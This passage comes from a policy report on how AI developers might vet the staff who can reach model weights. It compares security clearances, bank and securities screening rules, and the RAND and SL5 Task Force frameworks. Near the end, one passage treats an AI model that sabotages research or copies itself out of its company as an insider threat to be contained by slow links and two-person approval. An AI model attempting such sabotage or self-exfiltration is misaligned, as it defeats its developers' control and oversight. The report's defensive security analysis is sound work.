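After the government takes over the vetting, Part 117 still requires the company to run a programme that combines information about possible insider threats from security, computer and personnel records. The company also tracks security violations to spot patterns of carelessness, and applies a graduated scale of discipline. It inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies to the government that it has done so. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes without notice.

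A contractor must report adverse information about cleared employees to the government, though not rumour or innuendo. It must also tell the FBI in writing about actual, probable or possible espionage and sabotage. Since *Becker v. Philco* in 1967, courts have held that an employee may not be able to sue a contractor for defamation over reports these rules require. A company that voluntarily shared suspicions about an engineer with another employer could not rely on that protection.

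### Refusal and appeal

If the government denies or later revokes the engineer's clearance, the company must immediately keep her away from classified information. She may keep her job if the company has unclassified work for her.

SEAD 4 guarantees applicants who are refused a clearance at least the review procedures in Executive Order 12968, to the extent that the order makes them available. As President Clinton issued it in 1995, the order gives them a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel on which most members come from outside the security field. They may hire a lawyer at their own expense. An agency head can withhold these procedures where using them would damage national security, and SEAD 4 itself creates no right to go to court. Even so, the procedures give refused applicants much more explanation, and more chance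 to contest the decision, than AI developers promise in their published statements to anyone who fails their checks.

### How many people have clearances, and how long they wait

DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* counted over a million cleared contractor workers at 12,000 sites around the time the current rules took effect in 2021. The number of companies may have changed little since. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), testimony by Congress's auditor, describes a new computer system for vetting, meant for most federal agencies and over 13,000 industry organisations, though those organisations may not all hold facility clearances.

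The latest DCSA processing times for contractors' employees, as ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported them in 2026, are in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Waits have grown. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives earlier figures of 156 days for Secret clearances and 227 for Top Secret in the quarter ending in December 2025, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. The two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable.

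A shortage of investigators does not seem to be the main cause. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, reported in its *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) that DCSA's pending investigations, for government staff as well as contractors, had fallen 56% since January 2025, to about 117,000. The fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations had become 50 days quicker. The council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) put the backlog at about 100,700 the following quarter, against a target of roughly 80,000 by the end of September. ClearanceJobs reported that the backlog then rose again as demand for first-time investigations grew. Computers can collect records quickly, but a person still has to assess them, and adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels.

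None of these figures is a refusal rate, so they cannot show how selective the system is. A refusal rate would be as hard to interpret for defence contractors as for AI companies, particularly because contractors nominate only people they have already chosen to hire.

Clearance holders are also no longer reinvestigated every few years. The council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026) reports that periodic reinvestigations ended in June 2026, after a long shift to continuous vetting, in which automated checks run for as long as a person has access.

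### Why an AI company cannot use clearances to protect its own secrets

A company can have employees cleared only if it has a sponsor and there is a government requirement for it to access classified information, and each clearance request must serve a classified contract. A frontier developer therefore cannot have engineers cleared just because they can reach its model weights. Protecting trade secrets, however valuable, does not meet these conditions.

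Only the government can classify information, so the developer cannot solve this by declaring its weights classified. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, applies to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers would not normally qualify.

SEAD 4 also covers people in "sensitive positions", who could seriously harm national security even without access to classified information. These positions must be within a government agency or in support of one, so an engineer working only on a commercial product would not be covered, even if access to the weights of a very capable model could let them do that kind of harm. Covering such engineers would require a change of policy.

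A developer that does classified work for the government can get a facility clearance and have the government vet the staff who do that work. If some of them also handle the weights of its commercial models, the developer benefits from the vetting there too. But it may not request clearances for staff who have no classified work, and it cannot use what employees wrote on the SF-86 in its own decisions about access. It would also have to tell the government about foreign investors and perhaps restrict their influence.

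Contractors must also make every effort to keep non-citizens, including permanent residents, out of jobs that may require classified access. In rare cases the government can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorisation, if a specific contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. Even then, the person cannot see Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to their own country. An AI developer would therefore have almost no way to get a Canadian researcher vetted through the clearance system, even if she had designed its best training method.

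## How are employees of banks and securities firms screened?

An AI company cannot use the security clearance system just to protect its own secrets. Banks and brokers are in some ways a closer comparison, because they are also private employers guarding private assets, but federal law requires them to check the people they hire and turn some away. The main rules come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers with authority from Congress.

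### Who cannot work at a bank

Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working for an insured bank, controlling one or otherwise taking part in its affairs without the FDIC's prior written consent. The bar also covers people who entered a diversion programme, in which a court suspends or dismisses charges in return for something like restitution or community service. Banks may not let these people take part without that consent, and anyone who knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, up to five years in prison, or both.

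For certain federal crimes, including bank fraud, embezzlement from a bank and money laundering, the FDIC cannot consent for ten years unless it asks the sentencing court for an exception and the court grants one.

The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), the regulation that applies the current version of Section 19, requires every bank to make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into an applicant's history. Each bank can choose its method. It may make a conditional offer, but the applicant cannot start work until the bank has established that Section 19 does not bar them. The British standard described earlier, by contrast, lets people start before screening ends.

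Arrests and pending cases do not count under Section 19, but foreign convictions do. One commenter on the draft regulation objected that banks would struggle to investigate crimes abroad and might break foreign law by trying. The FDIC kept the requirement but said that if a country forbids such checks, the bank can comply by noting this in its file.

The bar usually doesn't cover independent contractors either, unless they are effectively employees or influence the bank's management or affairs. An AI developer that adopted this rule would need to change it, because a contractor with no say in management may have access to the servers that hold model weights.

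### How a barred person gets consent

Suppose a bank wants to hire a programmer who defrauded his previous employer three years ago, when he was 35. He was convicted of a state felony and has finished his probation. Either he or the bank can apply to the FDIC for consent to the hire.

The FDIC relies mainly on the applicant's FBI criminal record and must give him a copy so he can check it for mistakes. It considers his age at the time of the offence, how long ago it was, how it relates to the job, his work history and his letters of recommendation. It also considers how well the bank could supervise him and whether the bank's insurance against dishonest staff would cover him. The FDIC will not reconsider whether he was guilty, and he has to show that he is fit for the job.

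If the bank applied on his behalf, it must get the FDIC's consent again before significantly changing his security duties. This partly addresses the privilege creep described earlier. If the FDIC refuses, it must explain why in writing, and he has 60 days to request a hearing. He must normally wait a year before applying again.

### What Congress relaxed in 2022

The Fair Hiring in Banking Act, which took effect in December 2022, removed many people from the scope of Section 19. The bar now ends seven years after the offence, or five years after release for someone who went to prison. For people who were 21 or younger at the time of the offence, it ends 30 months after sentencing. These time limits do not apply to the federal crimes on the ten-year list. The Act also exempted drug possession, most misdemeanours more than a year old, many sealed or expunged convictions and, after one year,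 minor offences such as shoplifting and using a fake ID.

The FDIC acknowledges that the time limits can bar someone who got probation for longer than someone who went to prison. The programmer in the example got probation, so he must wait seven years from his last fraudulent act. If he had gone to prison for a year soon after that act, the bar would end about a year earlier.

Before the Act, applicants who persisted nearly always succeeded. According to the FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act Report to Congress* (2024), the agency acted on 345 substantially complete applications in the five years before it, approving 276 and denying none. The agency returned the rest or the applicants withdrew them, in some cases because they expected a denial, so the absence of denials overstates the agency's leniency. Between the Act and the report in December 2024, the agency had only 12 such applications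 to handle, ten of which turned out to be unnecessary.

It is unclear whether banks have become less safe as a result. One commenter asked the FDIC to collect figures on bank employees who reoffend, but the agency declined because collecting them from thousands of banks would be impractical. Without those figures, it is also hard to know how much crime the older, stricter bar prevented.

### Fingerprints for people who handle securities and money

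Congress added a fingerprinting requirement to the Securities Exchange Act in 1975 in response to a wave of theft. A large number of securities had gone missing in the late 1960s, and witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that organised crime was profiting from stolen certificates, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement* on Rule 17f-2(d) (2024). As with model weights, staff needed access to the paper certificates to do their jobs, and a thief could pass them to someone else who would find them valuable.

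The SEC implemented the requirement through Rule 17f-2, *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*. Brokers, dealers, clearing agencies and similar firms must fingerprint their partners, directors, officers and employees. A broker may exempt someone who does not sell securities, does not regularly handle securities, money or the original records of them, and does not directly supervise anyone who does. Because the exemption depends on access, a broker may exempt a marketing manager but not a junior clerk who processes payments.

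A firm that uses this exemption must keep a written notice that identifies the exempt positions and describes what the people in them do and which security measures keep people without fingerprint checks away from the securities, money and records. An AI developer could tie screening to access limits in the same way without any new law. It would list the jobs that involve access to weights, screen everyone in those jobs, and document how it keeps everyone else away from the weights.

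Brokers send the prints to FINRA, which passes them to the FBI and makes the results available to the employer. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review* (2024) gives three purposes for this: identifying employees who are a security risk, informing hiring decisions and deterring wrongdoers from applying. A fingerprint search can also reveal a conviction that a name search would miss because the person uses a false name, but only if the FBI already has that person's prints.

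FINRA enforces the requirement. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Fingerprinting Failures* describes a firm that agreed to pay $1.25 million and review how it identified unregistered staff who needed fingerprinting and screening. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures* describes another firm, whose procedures did not require these checks for unregistered people at its affiliates outside the United States and Canada. Large AI developers have offices in several countries and could easily make the same mistake.

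### Forms U4 and U5

People who sell securities to the public must also register with FINRA. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-05* explains the background check under Rule 3110(e), which took effect in July 2015. The employer must investigate the applicant's character, business reputation, qualifications and experience before it files Form U4, the application for registration. The employer certifies on the form that it has contacted the applicant's employers from the past three years.

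The employer has up to 30 days after filing the form to verify it, though FINRA encourages firms to finish before filing. Verification must include a national search of public records for convictions, bankruptcies, court judgments and liens (legal claims on property, often for unpaid debts). Credit reports and searches abroad are optional. In 2015, FINRA had an arrangement with one company to provide the basic search for $10 to $13 per applicant.

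A firm must file Form U5 when a registered employee leaves. Littler, an American employment law firm, says the form covers the reason for leaving and possible claims of investment misconduct. The next employer must read the latest U5 or show that it made a reasonable effort to get it. Both forms go into a central register, and FINRA publishes part of that register online so that investors can look up their adviser.

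FINRA and employers also use the register to find people subject to "statutory disqualification". The grounds, set out in Section 3(a)(39) of the Securities Exchange Act, include any felony conviction in the past ten years, a bar or suspension by a regulator, and certain court injunctions. A firm that still wants to employ such a person must ask FINRA for permission and can appeal to the SEC if FINRA refuses. Firms also use the register to identify people who need special supervision, which gives an employer with doubts about someone an alternative to rejecting them or trusting them fully.

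### What an AI company lacks without a statute

These laws require every competitor to run the check. Unlike an AI developer, a bank runs little risk of losing applicants to a less demanding rival over a Section 19 check, because the other 4,500 or so insured banks must make one too.

Finance law also gives employers access to FBI records, through Rule 17f-2 for securities firms and a 1972 appropriations act for banks. The act allows the FBI to share its identification records with banks, though Section 19 does not require them to take fingerprints. No comparable law covers engineers at AI companies. An AI company can pay a background-check firm to search court records, but those searches usually depend on a name and date of birth, which an impostor can falsify.

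A fixed list of disqualifying facts stops a firm from lowering its standards for an applicant it badly wants. A bank cannot overlook a recent fraud conviction even if the applicant is a brilliant programmer, whereas an AI developer can waive its own standard. Banks can still reject people whom Section 19 does not bar. A published list also helps applicants, who can find out in advance whether they qualify and, if not, how to seek an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither a list nor a procedure of this kind.

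A developer could copy some of this voluntarily. It could finish checks before people start work, publish its grounds for refusal and let applicants appeal to someone outside the hiring team. But it cannot give itself access to FBI records or force its rivals to report why a researcher left. If there were a Form U5 for AI researchers, a company could use it to damage the reputation of an employee who had criticised its safety practices.

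### Do past records predict misconduct?

All these rules are based on the assumption that people with a record of dishonesty are more likely to be dishonest again. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) tested a version of this assumption in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using FINRA's public register to follow all of the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015.

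FINRA sorts the entries in its register into 23 categories, many of which are not evidence of wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues counted only six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory actions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that were pending or that firms had rejected. By this measure, about 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and 0.6% acquired a new misconduct entry in an average year.

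Egan and colleagues then compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so that differences between employers or places could not explain the result. Advisers with a record of misconduct were 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit new misconduct that year, making them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Among currently registered advisers with any misconduct, 27% had more than one entry. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, that figure would be about 2%.

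The risk also fell with time. An adviser's chance of another entry was 11% in the year after the first, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. This decline gives some support to time limits like those in the 2022 Act, although even after nine years the risk was more than double the average. Egan and colleagues note that one offence can produce entries in more than one year, which would exaggerate the pattern. Such repeat entries could explain some of the 11%, but are unlikely to explain entries nine years later.

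Despite this strong result, a record is a poor guide to any one person. About 97% of advisers with a record got no new entry in a given year, and most new misconduct came from people with clean records. If 7% of advisers have a record and about 3% of those get a new entry each year, that is roughly 0.2% of all advisers, or a third of the 0.6% with new misconduct. A firm that refused everyone with a record would still have faced the other two-thirds of cases.

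The study does not show that mandatory checks prevent misconduct, because its data cover only advisers who had already passed the registration process, not the people whom the checks kept out. It also does not test criminal-record checks in particular, since about half of the misconduct entries were customer disputes. A quarter of the complaints in those disputes and in regulatory cases concerned the sale of unsuitable investments, which is very different from stealing trade secrets, and only about 7% concerned fraud.

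Egan and colleagues also found that a register does little if employers ignore it. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. The new employers hired them even though they could have looked up their records. The problem has lasted. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the same three economists put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen.

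### Why these checks would miss a spy

Financial screening relies on records of past dishonesty from courts, regulators and former employers. Planted applicants, and employees whom a state recruits after they are hired, may have no such record, so a fingerprint search would find nothing on them.

The checks are also weakest for people who have lived abroad. FINRA requires only a national search, and the FDIC accepts a note in the file if foreign law prevents an inquiry. A foreign government that does provide criminal records could leave out anything awkward about its own agent. The financial rules described here do not require employers to ask about relatives abroad, foreign contacts or divided loyalties, which are central to a clearance investigation. FINRA's search for bankruptcies, judgments and liens does overlap with the financial part of a clearance investigation, and could reveal someone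 who is vulnerable to a bribe.

Finance also has customers who notice missing money and complain, and their complaints supply many of the entries in FINRA's register. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an AI company may never learn of the theft. An AI industry register would therefore have few entries and would probably omit the most capable thieves.

Banks and AI developers also face different losses. The FDIC consents only on condition that the bank's insurance covers the person, and an insurer can repay stolen money. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a copy of a model, no payment would get it back, so an AI developer has reason to worry about much smaller risks than a bank does.

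Financial screening is still useful against more ordinary insiders, such as an engineer with a fraud conviction who would steal for money. It is cheap and does not involve judging anyone's loyalty. For the few people who can copy weights or change permissions, an AI developer would need enquiries closer to those in a clearance investigation.

### The three systems compared

The table leaves out AI company staff who have clearances for government work.

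| | AI developers | Defence contractors | Banks and securities firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the check | The company | The government, for staff who need classified access | Congress, the FDIC, the SEC and FINRA |
| Who performs it | The company or a firm it hires | Government investigators, after the contractor nominates someone | The employer; the FBI searches fingerprints for securities firms |
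| Which records are open | Public and commercial records, referees | The SF-86, credit and police records, federal agency files, secret intelligence | FBI criminal records, public records; for securities staff, also FINRA's register |
| What disqualifies | The company's own judgement, with no published standard | Unresolved doubt under thirteen guidelines | Banks: convictions for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering. Securities firms: statutory disqualification |
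| What appeal exists | None announced, beyond correcting wrong data | Written reasons, a chance to reply and a review panel, with national security exceptions | Banks: FDIC consent, then a hearing. Securities firms: an application to FINRA, then the SEC |
| When checks repeat | No published interval | Continuously, by automated checks | No fixed interval; a new conviction can end the job, and firms must update Form U4 within 30 days of learning of a change |

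## What do the security frameworks for AI model weights ask for?

Neither the clearance system nor banking law gives AI developers a ready-made way to vet their staff. Outside researchers have partly filled this gap with security frameworks that match protective measures to the attackers a company wants to stop. The main frameworks build on the five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in its 2024 report on model weights. They recommend little or no vetting at the lower levels and something close to a government clearance at the top, which a private company may be unable to provide.

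### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND started from 38 ways of stealing model weights, including bribery, extortion and getting a planted candidate hired. Experts scored the feasibility of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. RAND generally put a protective measure at the lowest level where the attack it blocks scored above 1, then adjusted the results after more discussion with the experts. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

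Security level 1 (SL1) in RAND's framework should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and random attackers. Its only personnel measure is basic security training for new employees. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have not targeted the company specifically. At this level, the training becomes compulsory and regular, the company installs monitoring software for network access, and it runs drills to find and teach employees who ignore the rules. RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 covers, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

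SL3 is the first level meant to defend against insiders, alongside criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and well-funded terrorist organisations. A company at this level runs an insider-threat programme, gives staff a way to report security risks, and tells them that it monitors what they do with the weights. It also hires outside experts to attack its systems, and some of these tests simulate an insider.

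Even at SL3, RAND relies more on limiting what insiders can do than on vetting them. It recommends giving fewer people access to the weights, having those people work through software that makes copying difficult, and requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive operations. These limits also work against a hacker who has stolen an employee's login, whereas a background check on the employee does not.

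SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year. The company keeps its insider-threat programme and tightens the physical limits on trusted staff. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights, nobody may bring devices near those machines, and the company carefully logs all access.

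SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thinks even those states rarely mount such operations, but a state that does can prepare a job candidate for years or recruit several employees at once, so vetting matters most at this level.

RAND describes these lists as starting points rather than a complete standard. Its experts agreed much more about what criminals and other weaker attackers can do than about what states can, so the case for any particular measure at SL4 or SL5 is less settled.

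RAND's scale makes company promises easier to compare. In May 2025, Anthropic added an exception for "sophisticated" insiders to its ASL-3 standard. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so Anthropic promised less protection against insiders than SL3 requires.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five classes of attacker for algorithmic insights, but with a separate scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its training methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

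ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds an insider-threat programme and formal rules for labelling sensitive information. ISL4 and ISL5 add vetting to a government standard and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some measures at these levels may be impossible without government help.

Strict vetting starts only at ISL4, even though the study's participants thought that the least capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses. Many of those weaknesses are things like careless talk at a conference or over dinner, which training addresses better than a background check. Strict vetting is for the rarer case of an employee who means to pass on secrets.

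Strict vetting also takes more work for insights than for weights, because a company would have to investigate everyone who understands a training method, not just a few custodians. It could reduce that work by telling fewer people, but researchers who cannot discuss each other's methods will probably make slower progress.

### A proposal for the government to design the checks

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government help AI companies prepare for SL5. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote the essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He argues that AI companies will not spend enough on security by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with a model, and because a company that spends heavily can fall behind rivals that don't.

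As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' safety frameworks as they stood when he wrote. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, so it had not promised to withstand insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

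Nevo wants the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. CISA would work with DCSA, the agency that vets most defence contractors' employees. He acknowledges that the screening may require exceptions to employment law and points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

The essay does not specify which records the new screening would cover or who would carry it out. Who carries it out matters because companies have no access to government intelligence about an applicant's foreign contacts. If DCSA investigated applicants, companies could benefit from that intelligence without seeing it, but if CISA only designed the process, they would gain only a better checklist.

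Nevo also wants to protect employees from people who might pressure them. AI staff would have a clear procedure for contacting the government if they received a threat or noticed something suspicious, and anyone able to undermine the security of an important system single-handedly might eventually get special protection. An employee who is being blackmailed may be more willing to ask for help if the procedure doesn't start by treating him as a suspect.

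He also proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, sometimes using an insider's credentials. These exercises start from the premise that vetting has failed, so they would measure how much a company depends on it.

### The SL5 Task Force's standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed personnel rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach SL5. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard (0.1, from March 2026) therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, and the Task Force does not expect companies to adopt the whole standard now.

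The standard is designed to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, whose models may by then be worth more for developing their successors than for serving customers.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves some details for each organisation to decide. For example, it requires organisations to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them at intervals, but it doesn't set the intervals. The standard specifies some of these details for AI companies.

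The company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for weight custodians, the people entrusted with the weights. The level depends on the job's access to security-critical systems and to "covered models", those the company has decided need SL5 protection. The company reviews each position every year and whenever its duties change significantly. Outside developers' staff are also assigned levels.

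The *Sensitivity Levels Framework*, a companion document that the Task Force dates to November 2025, contains the precise tier definitions, adjudication criteria and monitoring thresholds. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the standard, explained on the discussion site Hacker News in January 2026, posting as luiscosio, that a company labels its assets, such as weights, training data and test sets, by how sensitive they are. Each label determines who can access the asset, where it can run and what the company must log. A job's tier presumably follows from the most sensitive asset its holder can access.

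Employees at every tier fill in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the government's SF-86. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully consult, more deeply at higher tiers. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the employee and their referees about the employee's character and reliability.

Asking everyone to complete such a form goes further than NPSA's advice to British infrastructure operators, which reserves financial enquiries for the top tier of jobs. If the private form closely resembles the original, the company will also hold a file of its employees' debts and foreign relatives that a blackmailer could use. The standard's list of critical assets covers models, research, and the models' inputs and outputs, but not personnel files. A company that collected these forms would be wise to protect them almost as carefully as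 its weights.

New employees may get provisional access before their vetting ends, as long as the company applies extra controls in the meantime.

**Rescreening.** The company must rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months, and the interval shortens with each tier to 13 months at SenL-5. Over five years, someone at SenL-5 would go through only one more repeat check than someone at SenL-1, four rather than three. The company must also rescreen anyone whose behaviour triggers a warning in its monitoring and, to deal with privilege creep, anyone who moves to a job at a higher level.

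Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 must sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, employees must also give notice of travel and accept that some actions need two people's approval. SenL-5 adds special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Everyone must sign again at least once a year.

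Monitoring increases in the same way, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems. A team of security, legal and personnel staff reviews any warnings and can suspend someone's access.

The standard's most protected areas are Red Zones, which are windowless, shielded rooms based on the government's specifications for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. A SenL-5 employee must accompany anyone else, including suppliers and SenL-4 staff, for the whole visit, and the company logs what those visitors do.

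Important operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. The guidance recommends enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Thiergart and colleagues say the rule is especially important because private vetting can fail to catch sophisticated adversaries.

### How the tiers would apply to one company

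Suppose a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, trains a model and decides to protect it at SL5. The standard describes the top and bottom tiers more clearly than those between, so placements in the middle tiers are a matter of judgement.

Larkfield's recruiter uses email, a calendar and the personnel system, which puts her at SenL-1. She completes the Private SF-86, passes baseline checks and signs a confidentiality agreement. A recruiter who works for a foreign state could help a planted candidate get an interview or warn him what the company will ask. If she also handles the disclosure forms, she could identify colleagues who are vulnerable to blackmail. SenL-1 looks sensible if the only concern is theft of the model, but Larkfield might reasonably put its recruiter at a higher level because of these other risks.

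A product engineer builds the app that customers use to access Larkfield's older, public models. He can change code that matters to the business but cannot reach the protected model, so SenL-2 seems right. He has the same duties as the recruiter but is rescreened somewhat more often. If he later applies to the team that maintains the permission system, Larkfield must screen him for the higher level before he joins.

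The researcher is harder to place. She tests the protected model before release by sending it queries, and she never sees the weights. SenL-3 is still a plausible level for her because the standard also protects a model's outputs, since someone who collects enough of them can use them to train an imitation. At that level, she must report foreign contacts and cannot freely take a second job. A colleague who studies the model's internal workings needs to use the weights directly and probably belongs at SenL-4, where Larkfield would also interview him and his referees.

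The standard's physical rules create a problem for both researchers, because any system with network access to the protected model has to be inside a Red Zone, where only SenL-5 staff can be without an escort. Larkfield could move its researchers up to SenL-5, with the interviews and restrictions that involves, but this would greatly increase the number of people who can enter the most protected rooms unescorted. It could instead pay custodians to sit with the researchers all day, but this is hardly practical for a large team. A company applying the standard would probably need another category of room for people who use the model but never handle its weights.

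The custodian is at SenL-5. Larkfield interviews her and her referees, screens her every 13 months and monitors her work closely. She tells Larkfield about trips in advance, reports foreign contacts and accepts restrictions on what she does after she leaves.

| Tier | Larkfield employee | Vetting, in addition to the Private SF-86 | Duties | Screened again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Recruiter | Baseline checks | Confidentiality; accepts monitoring | Every 18 months |
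| SenL-2 | Product engineer | Somewhat deeper checks | Same as SenL-1 | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Researcher who queries the unreleased model | Deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-4 | Researcher who needs direct use of the weights | Interviews with employee and referees | Also gives notice of travel; accepts two-person approval | Between 13 and 18 months |
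| SenL-5 | Weight custodian | Interviews with employee and referees | Also follows custodian rules; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes the custodian two months after her last check. Her next check is 11 months away and might find nothing. But she cannot be alone with the machines, and they run only code that Larkfield has tested and signed. The connection out of the area that holds the weights is also deliberately slow. The standard leaves the exact speed for later work, but if the weights filled two terabytes and the connection allowed one gigabyte a day, copying them all would take more than five years.

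Her best chance to steal the weights would be during a legitimate transfer. When Larkfield needs to move more data than the slow connection can carry, it must use encrypted physical media, and someone could steal or swap a drive. She would need a second person to approve the transfer, so the intelligence service would have to recruit or deceive a colleague too. The government catalogue suggests rotating these duties, which makes it harder to know in advance whom to recruit, though an attacker with $1 billion might still succeed.

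Slow connections and two-person approval might also restrain a misbehaving AI model, which background checks cannot do. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as another kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

### A second path through the government

The SL5 Task Force has since revised its account of screening. Its *Personnel Screening*, a page from what appears to be an author's June 2026 working copy of the standard, describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research and sets out two ways to do it.

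One path is a formal partnership in which the government uses its existing powers to investigate AI staff and adjudicate their cases, and repeats the investigations as often as its own rules require. The Task Force expects this to give the strongest assurance but says it may need new legal authority. That is a serious obstacle because contractors' clearances currently cover only classified work. The other path is the Sensitivity Levels, which a company can use without the government taking part, although the Task Force says they would work much better if the government shared information.

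The revised page no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews. The SL5 Task Force may have dropped them or left them to the companion framework. The rescreening intervals have not changed. The Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, from the same working copy, also keeps the five tiers, the interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5, and the two-person rule in Red Zones.

The government path is also hard to reconcile with the goal of switching to SL5 within six months, because a contractor's Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months. Unless the government worked faster for AI companies, the companies would have to start getting their custodians vetted before deciding that they needed SL5.

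### What the authors are unsure about

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, but they do not know whether that is strong enough for SL5. A Private SF-86 can ask applicants to list their foreign contacts, but if an applicant leaves out a handler, the company has no intelligence files to check the list against. Interviews help only if a referee knows something and will talk about it. This seems a large gap against the kind of attacker the standard describes, who could spend years preparing a candidate.

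Another weakness is that the company judges its own staff. If Larkfield badly wants a brilliant researcher whose finances look suspicious, nobody outside the company can stop it from passing him. An outside auditor who reviewed a sample of cases would reduce this risk. A similar concern applies to buildings. Under the standard, a company's own security chief certifies that its Red Zones meet the specifications, and the paper questions whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

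The paper also does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Screening them requires a way to decide when foreign records are equivalent to American ones. If the test is too strict, the company loses good researchers because their home countries keep poor records or refuse to share them. If it is too lenient, the checks are weakest for people whose records a hostile government controls.

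Finally, they are unsure how much of the monitoring is feasible in states with restrictive laws. They name California's privacy and background-report laws and Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints. California's laws matter especially because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters there. The June working copy of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists all of these issues as unresolved.

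### Who contributed, and whether any company has adopted it

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described the Task Force as a group of around 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026, the standard referred to a technical group of 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators, as well as a separate advisory group of senior executives.

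The standard's acknowledgements name Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, who holds the top security post at OpenAI. They also name Vijay Bolina, who formerly held the equivalent post at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. According to the standard, these people contributed information and do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement makes it less likely that the requirements reflect a poor understanding of how AI companies work, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

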